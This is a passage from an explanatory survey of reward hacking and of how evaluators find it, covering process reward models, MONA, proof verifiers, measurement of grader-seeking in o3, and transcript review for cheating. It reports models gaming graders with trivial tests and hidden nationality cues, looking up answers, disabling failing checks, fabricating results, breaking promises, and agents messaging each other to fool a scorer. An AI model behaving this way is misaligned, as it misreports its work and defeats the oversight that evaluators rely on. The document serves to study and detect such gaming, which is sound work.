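When the reward was the product of step scores, restricting the PRM to failed groups raised the small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. The larger model lost only about a point when it trained on PRM scores alone, so the collapse that Tiwari and colleagues saw probably depends partly on using a weak model and very hard problems.

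The gain over plain answer checking is modest. *VeriGate* reports improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. In percentage points, the gains are 3.0 and 1.6. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50% on AIME, came from solving three of the 30 problems instead of two. Dr. GRPO, an improved version of answer-only training, brought the small model to 26.6%, only about a point below VeriGate.

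A second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, was not used in training and so provided a check for gaming. On a set of hard problems, the model trained only on the Qwen PRM scored 0.51 with that PRM but 0.03 with Math-Shepherd's. The VeriGate model scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right. The large gap between the first model's two scores is good evidence of gaming. *VeriGate* also concludes that its model reasons better, but this is less certain because Math-Shepherd's PRM misses most mistakes in hard problems.

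The design relies on the PRM for the hardest problems, but *VeriGate* shows that PRM scores match correctness least well on hard problem sets. Adding up step scores could also reward a model for padding its solutions with safe steps. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes PURE, whose developers object to adding up step scores for a similar reason and use the lowest score instead. But Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest score, with the Qwen PRM, and their model learned to write almost nothing.

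The survey also mentions PROF, which compares step grades with outcome grades and removes solutions where the two conflict. This would remove the theatre ticket solution, whose two mistakes cancel out, as well as a solution with plausible steps and a wrong answer. It can't catch a flawed solution that both graders wrongly accept.

### Rewarding an action by approval instead of results

The methods so far try to make the reward harder to game. Another approach limits how far ahead training teaches a model to plan. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the version of process supervision that Byrnes criticised, in which an overseer judges each action without seeing its results.

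Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total of its own reward and all later ones. With MONA, training adjusts action i to increase only

r_i + A_i,

where r_i is the immediate reward and A_i is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The model can still learn to make long plans, but only if the overseer can see why each part is a good idea.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage. Suppose simple and thorough tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the code then scores 1.0 on the simple tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.9 with simple tests and 1.5 with thorough ones, so the model learns to write simple tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing the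 tests is 0.9 either way, so training doesn't favor tests that are easier to pass.

The results fit this reasoning. The ordinarily trained model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as sets in which every test had the same expected output. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model earned less reward but wrote better code. Both models received the same grades for each step, so grading the steps didn't prevent gaming by itself. Keeping later rewards from influencing the choice of tests also mattered.

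The second experiment involved loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinarily trained model scored higher than it should have been able to without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as a fair decision-maker could, and changing the nationality had no effect on its performance.

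In the third experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected this. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one block and collected two points. With MONA, the agent pushed in one block as intended. With less accurate approval, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but at some settings it still succeeded without blocking the camera.

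Farquhar and colleagues also describe a failed auction experiment. They expected ordinary training to teach two bidding agents to collude, but the agents never settled on colluding, so the experiment couldn't test whether MONA would prevent it.

Approval has to come from judging the action rather than from trying it out. When the researchers ran a variant of the loan experiment in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and its result served as the approval for the rewritten application, decisions soon depended on nationality again. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues rule out step labels like Math-Shepherd's, which come from completing a solution and checking the answer.

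MONA limits how well a model can perform. Farquhar and colleagues agree with Byrnes that a strategy like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They prove that the method can find the best possible strategy if approval perfectly reflects an action's long-term value, and that approval based on an expert's prospects produces a model at least as good as the expert. Real overseers are less accurate than these theorems require. The experiments don't show how much performance is lost in general, since in the programming task MONA reduced only the measured reward and improved the quality that mattered.

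The method also doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. A model could also mislead the overseer about how useful an action is. Developers therefore need steps small enough for the overseer to judge well. Farquhar and colleagues propose MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct gaming in those systems.

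### Graders for whole proofs

In many mathematical tasks, the result is a proof, so there is no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and checks them. Training rewards it for finding and repairing faults in its own proof before submitting it. DeepSeek first trained a verifier to find faults in proofs, then alternated between using the verifier to improve the proof writer and using the writer's new proofs to improve the verifier.

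Like other graders that write critiques, a verifier can reject a bad proof but cite a fault that isn't there. DeepSeek therefore added what it calls meta-verification, a check on whether the reported faults are real. According to *DeepSeekMath-V2*, this substantially reduced the number of invented faults. As the proofs became harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computing power to check them and turned the results into new training labels without human help.

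The second check makes gaming harder, but it is also a learned judgement. If similar models write the proofs, find the faults and check those findings, they may all accept the same mistake. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues call this an echo chamber and recommend using graders with different designs and training data.

Formal proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle avoid the problem. The author has to write the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and the program accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. An elaborate but flawed argument fails, and so does an empty one. Errors can remain only in the statement of the theorem, including the definitions it uses.

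Such errors can still matter. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program sorts lists correctly, and formally states that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement, and Lean would accept a valid proof of it. The developer also needed to state that the output contains the same items as the input. People still have to check that the statement says what they meant, but this is usually much easier than checking a long proof. The survey describes this as moving people from verifying correctness to verifying intent. Formal verification works only for claims that someone can express formally, which excludes most business advice and medical judgement.

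### Siding with the grader as training proceeds

A model can game a grader by repeating what has earned a high reward, even if it has no concept of a grader. A more capable model may also form beliefs about what its grader rewards and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured this tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI.

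A model that follows its grader is hard to distinguish from one that follows its developer, because both behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If the model's style shifts toward what the grader supposedly rewards, even though users want the opposite, the model is following the grader.

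Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the results changed much less during training, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority.

The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by using it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. Between the early and late versions, the rate of broken promises rose from 40% to 87% in the first group and fell from 24% to 9% in the second. The gap between the groups also widened in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports.

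Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also applied the method to models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In one choice of coding style, OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the cheating version.

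The trend in o3 was clear on short Python tasks and in the promise test, but mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma. Later versions might absorb the invented documents better, but the researchers looked into this and several other explanations and found none that accounted for the results. The results don't show how a released model behaves after safety training.

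The researchers suspect training on outcomes is the main cause, because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost any task. If they are right, replacing a step grader with a reliable answer check won't remove the tendency. It would only bring the reward closer to what the developer wants on the tasks the check covers.

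## Checking evaluation transcripts for invalid successes

An automatic test can pass an agent that didn't do the task as intended. Evaluators can look for such invalid successes by reading the transcript, which records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and the results it got back. This is process supervision used for measurement instead of training. A person or another model judges whether each pass is valid, and the verdict changes only the score. The agent therefore can't learn to please the reviewer, as models learned to please step graders in training, unless the developer later trains it on the verdicts.

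Some passes are invalid because the agent cheated, for example by looking up the answer. Others are invalid because a faulty test accepted an honest but incomplete repair. An agent may also pass a sound test with work that nobody could use because it is unreadable or ignores the project's rules. Whether unusable work counts as an invalid success depends on what the test is meant to represent. A company that wants finished software would call it invalid, while a researcher who only wants to know whether models can locate bugs might not.

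Faulty tests also reject correct solutions, as OpenAI found when it audited coding benchmarks. An evaluator who reviews only the passes can only lower the score, so it is worth reading some failures too.

### CAISI's search for cheating

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old evaluation transcripts for cheating and published the results in late 2025. CAISI's *Background* to that work counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule or didn't understand that it was doing something wrong. This definition suits measurement because a looked-up answer inflates the score in all these cases. Scores are also inflated by different amounts for different models, which puts models that keep to the spirit of the task at a disadvantage.

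CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a reviewer made up of three language models. Each model received the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what not to flag. Each model then returned a confidence from 1 to 10 and the numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person could check them. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful cheat.

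| Benchmark | Task | Successful cheating that CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 tasks) | Find a secret string by hacking a system | GPT-5 found solutions online three times and o3 once |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Repair a bug | o4-mini fitted its code to the tests on five tasks, and o3 read a later version of the code on two |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Exploit a particular software flaw | At least five models caused the required effect without using the flaw |

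In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a flaw that sends a server into an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed one task by disabling the check that was failing.

Five invalid passes in 498 tasks raise a score by only one percentage point, but each CVE-Bench task is worth almost seven points, so a single loophole there can change a ranking. CAISI found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed right. The reviewer may have missed some cheating, so CAISI doesn't present the counts as definitive for any model.

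### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then used GPT-5 to review 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks. On AssistantBench, where agents research questions on the web, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer in a published dataset or paper. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. One inserted "reasonable" constants into a script and then claimed to have reproduced a study's results.

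The review also found a mistake in the setup of TAU-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The benchmark's official agent reads a file of worked examples, and that file contained real test questions. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded the results.

Some failures were also doubtful. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. The researchers can't say how many of these tasks the agents would otherwise have completed, because finding out would require rerunning each one from the point of failure.

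To check GPT-5's reviews, people read samples of 31 to 49 flagged runs on three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. However, these flags were about whether agents had followed instructions or checked their work, not whether they had cheated. Nobody systematically checked the unflagged runs, because finding a missed problem in a long transcript is much harder than confirming a reported one. Eight is therefore probably the minimum number of looked-up answers.

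### Automatic passes and expert judgement

The research organisation METR has twice compared automatic test results with expert opinions of the same code. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff reviewed 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed the tests, and found none ready to use. They estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on a typical task. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and one didn't implement the main function correctly.

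In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects, who decide which changes those projects accept, reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models. They also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each repair. They approved only 68% of the human repairs, so part of any rejection rate reflects how much maintainers' opinions vary.

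METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 0.68. On average, the models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of tasks. The maintainers would have accepted about 21%, or roughly 32% after the adjustment, which is 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI repair as a good human one. They may have been easier on the human repairs, since some maintainers could have recognised code already in their project.

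Some of the rejected repairs didn't fix the bug or broke other code, so they are clearly invalid successes. Maintainers rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. It adds that better instructions might solve many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

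### How often current agents cheat

The most recent comparison of cheating rates comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the figures below come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

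| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

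An evaluator can't correct a benchmark score by subtracting these rates, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios to measure cheating and a model may cheat more or less often on other tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity tests. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods affect cheating more than ability does.

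Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 pre-registered experiments with six leading models. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Evaluators who want independent runs therefore need to keep agents from communicating, which can be difficult. According to Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

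### Environments with planted shortcuts

If an evaluator plants a shortcut in the test, a simple program can detect when an agent takes it. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) did this with text-based games in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They gave the agent a simulated file system and hid a file in it containing, for example, the answer to a word puzzle. The program records a hack whenever the agent opens the file. Other games contain a bug the agent can exploit, or a file that lets it insert text into what its opponent reads.

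Twelve models played 21 games in series of three and took a planted shortcut in 17.2% of the series on average. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and it depended heavily on the kind of shortcut. For example, GPT-5.4-mini exploited bugs in 40% of series but never took any of the other shortcuts. In separate experiments with five models, harder games generally led to more hacking, and explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the method to realistic programming and command-line tasks.

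The program needs no judgement about what the agent intended, but it also counts an agent that opens the answer file by accident as a hacker. It can't detect shortcuts that the designers didn't plant. An evaluator could also use planted shortcuts to check transcript reviewers, because the evaluator knows which runs contain a hack and can count how many the reviewers find.

### Correcting a score for reviewer errors

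Suppose 600 of 1,000 runs pass, and a reviewer reads all 600 and flags 60 as invalid. Subtracting the flagged runs gives a success rate of 54.0%. But reviewers make mistakes. Suppose this one catches 80% of invalid passes and wrongly flags 2% of valid ones. If x passes are invalid, the expected number of flags is

0.8x + 0.02(600 − x) = 60.

This gives x = 48/0.78, or about 62 invalid passes, and a corrected success rate of 53.8%. The correction is small because the reviewer misses about 12 invalid passes and wrongly flags about 11 valid ones, so the errors nearly cancel.

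With P passes, F flags, a catch rate c and a false-alarm rate a, the number of invalid passes is

x = (F − aP)/(c − a).

This is a form of the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for scores based on a language model's judgements. The table shows how much the result depends on the reviewer's error rates, with the number of flags fixed at 60.

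| Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Invalid passes | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 62 | 53.8% |
| 50% | 2% | 100 | 50.0% |
| 20% | 2% | 267 | 33.3% |
| 80% | 0% | 75 | 52.5% |
| 80% | 5% | 40 | 56.0% |
| 80% | 10% | 0 | 60.0% |

If the reviewer catches only half of the invalid passes, the corrected rate falls to 50.0%. False alarms matter just as much, because valid passes far outnumber invalid ones. A reviewer that wrongly flags 10% of valid passes would flag 60 even if every pass were valid.

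*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the reviewer is weak. When the reviewer catches 20% of invalid passes, each additional flag raises the estimated number of invalid passes by 5.6, compared with 1.3 when it catches 80%.

To estimate these rates, people have to label a sample of runs, including some that the reviewer didn't flag. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations, recommends this, ideally with labellers who don't know the reviewer's verdicts. In the example, only about 12 of the 540 unflagged passes are invalid, so a random sample of 100 of them would contain about two, far too few for a good estimate of the catch rate. The evaluator can include more of the suspicious runs, such as successes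 in very few steps, but then has to weight the sample to correct for this.

A review that flags no transcripts can be weak evidence that there were no invalid successes. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI reviewer that recognised about a fifth of the problem patterns in conversations with transaction agents. It concluded that, without independent human labels, a report of no problems puts no limit on the true rate. A known catch rate makes some limit possible. For example, a reviewer with an independent 20% chance of catching each invalid pass would miss all of 14 such passes only about 4% of the time. But if the reviewer never recognises a certain kind of cheating, any number of those cases could go unflagged.

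An evaluator who reuses the reviewer's error rates for a new model also assumes that the reviewer is equally accurate on both models. Suppose the two models each have 600 passes and 60 flags, but the second cheats more subtly, so the reviewer catches 50% of its invalid passes instead of 80%. The second model's true success rate is then about 50%, and an estimate based on the old catch rate would be almost four percentage points too high.

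### What reviewers miss

A transcript doesn't always show why an agent did something. Some developers don't give outside evaluators full access to a model's reasoning, and AISI lacked it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. AISI found that even when it had access, models often wrote nothing about the cheating action. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes at each step, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classified as cheating. Reviewers can still read the commands, which is enough to detect a web search for the answer. It is harder to tell whether an agent worked out a solution or reproduced it from its training data.

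Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Dubois and colleagues warn that AI reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript, lose track of long records and favour text from similar models. Asking reviewers to quote the transcript makes false reports easier to catch. Evaluators also have to retest a reviewer whenever they change the model behind it.

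People could read every transcript instead, but this takes a lot of time. AISI's earlier study, *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, analysed 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. At half an hour each, reading them all would take one person more than a year and a half of full-time work. Reading a small sample is feasible but can easily miss rare cheating. If 1% of passes are invalid, a random sample of 50 passes will include no invalid ones about 60% of the time.

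### Choosing the criteria before seeing the scores

Reviewers also need to know what counts as cheating, and the task instructions may not make this clear. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes this problem in CAISI's own rules. CAISI hadn't told models not to look up Cybench solutions online. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden them to look up additional details of the flaw, but it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable because human security researchers do the same. The new rules allow models to download the source code, forbid them to look up published analyses of the flaw, and state that causing the effect without using the flaw counts as failure. The reviewer also raised fewer false alarms with the clearer rules.

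Borderline cases remain. In some SWE-bench Verified runs, Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes to the project but not at the official fix for its task. One evaluator might reject a pass from such a run because a developer can't see code that hasn't been written yet, and another might accept it because the agent still had to write its own fix.

An evaluator who decides this after seeing the scores can choose the winner. Suppose model A passes 600 of 1,000 tasks and model B passes 580, and looking at later changes helped with 50 of A's passes and 10 of B's. A leads 600 to 580 if the evaluator accepts these passes, but B leads 570 to 550 if they are excluded. Either rule is defensible, so the evaluator should commit to one in advance, as with the treatment of refusals described earlier.

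Evaluators also need to decide beforehand how to treat invalid passes. CAISI suggests either discarding those runs or marking them as failures. In the earlier example, marking the 62 invalid passes as failures gives a success rate of 53.8%, while discarding them gives 538 out of 938, or 57.4%. Discarding tends to inflate the success rate of a model that cheats mainly on hard tasks, because it removes those tasks from the total. Marking the runs as failures can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. But the resulting rate measures how often the model delivers valid work, which is probably what most users want to know.

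A pre-registration can therefore include the reviewer's model version and instructions, the definition of an invalid pass with examples, the confidence threshold for a flag, and the number of unflagged runs that people will check. Evaluators can develop these rules on old transcripts, as CAISI did, then apply them to new ones.

No list will cover every way of cheating, so CAISI gives its reviewers an "other" category for new ones. A team that finds a new kind of cheating can search every model's transcripts for it. People who don't know which model produced each transcript can then decide which passes count as cheating, and the team can publish the scores with and without those passes.
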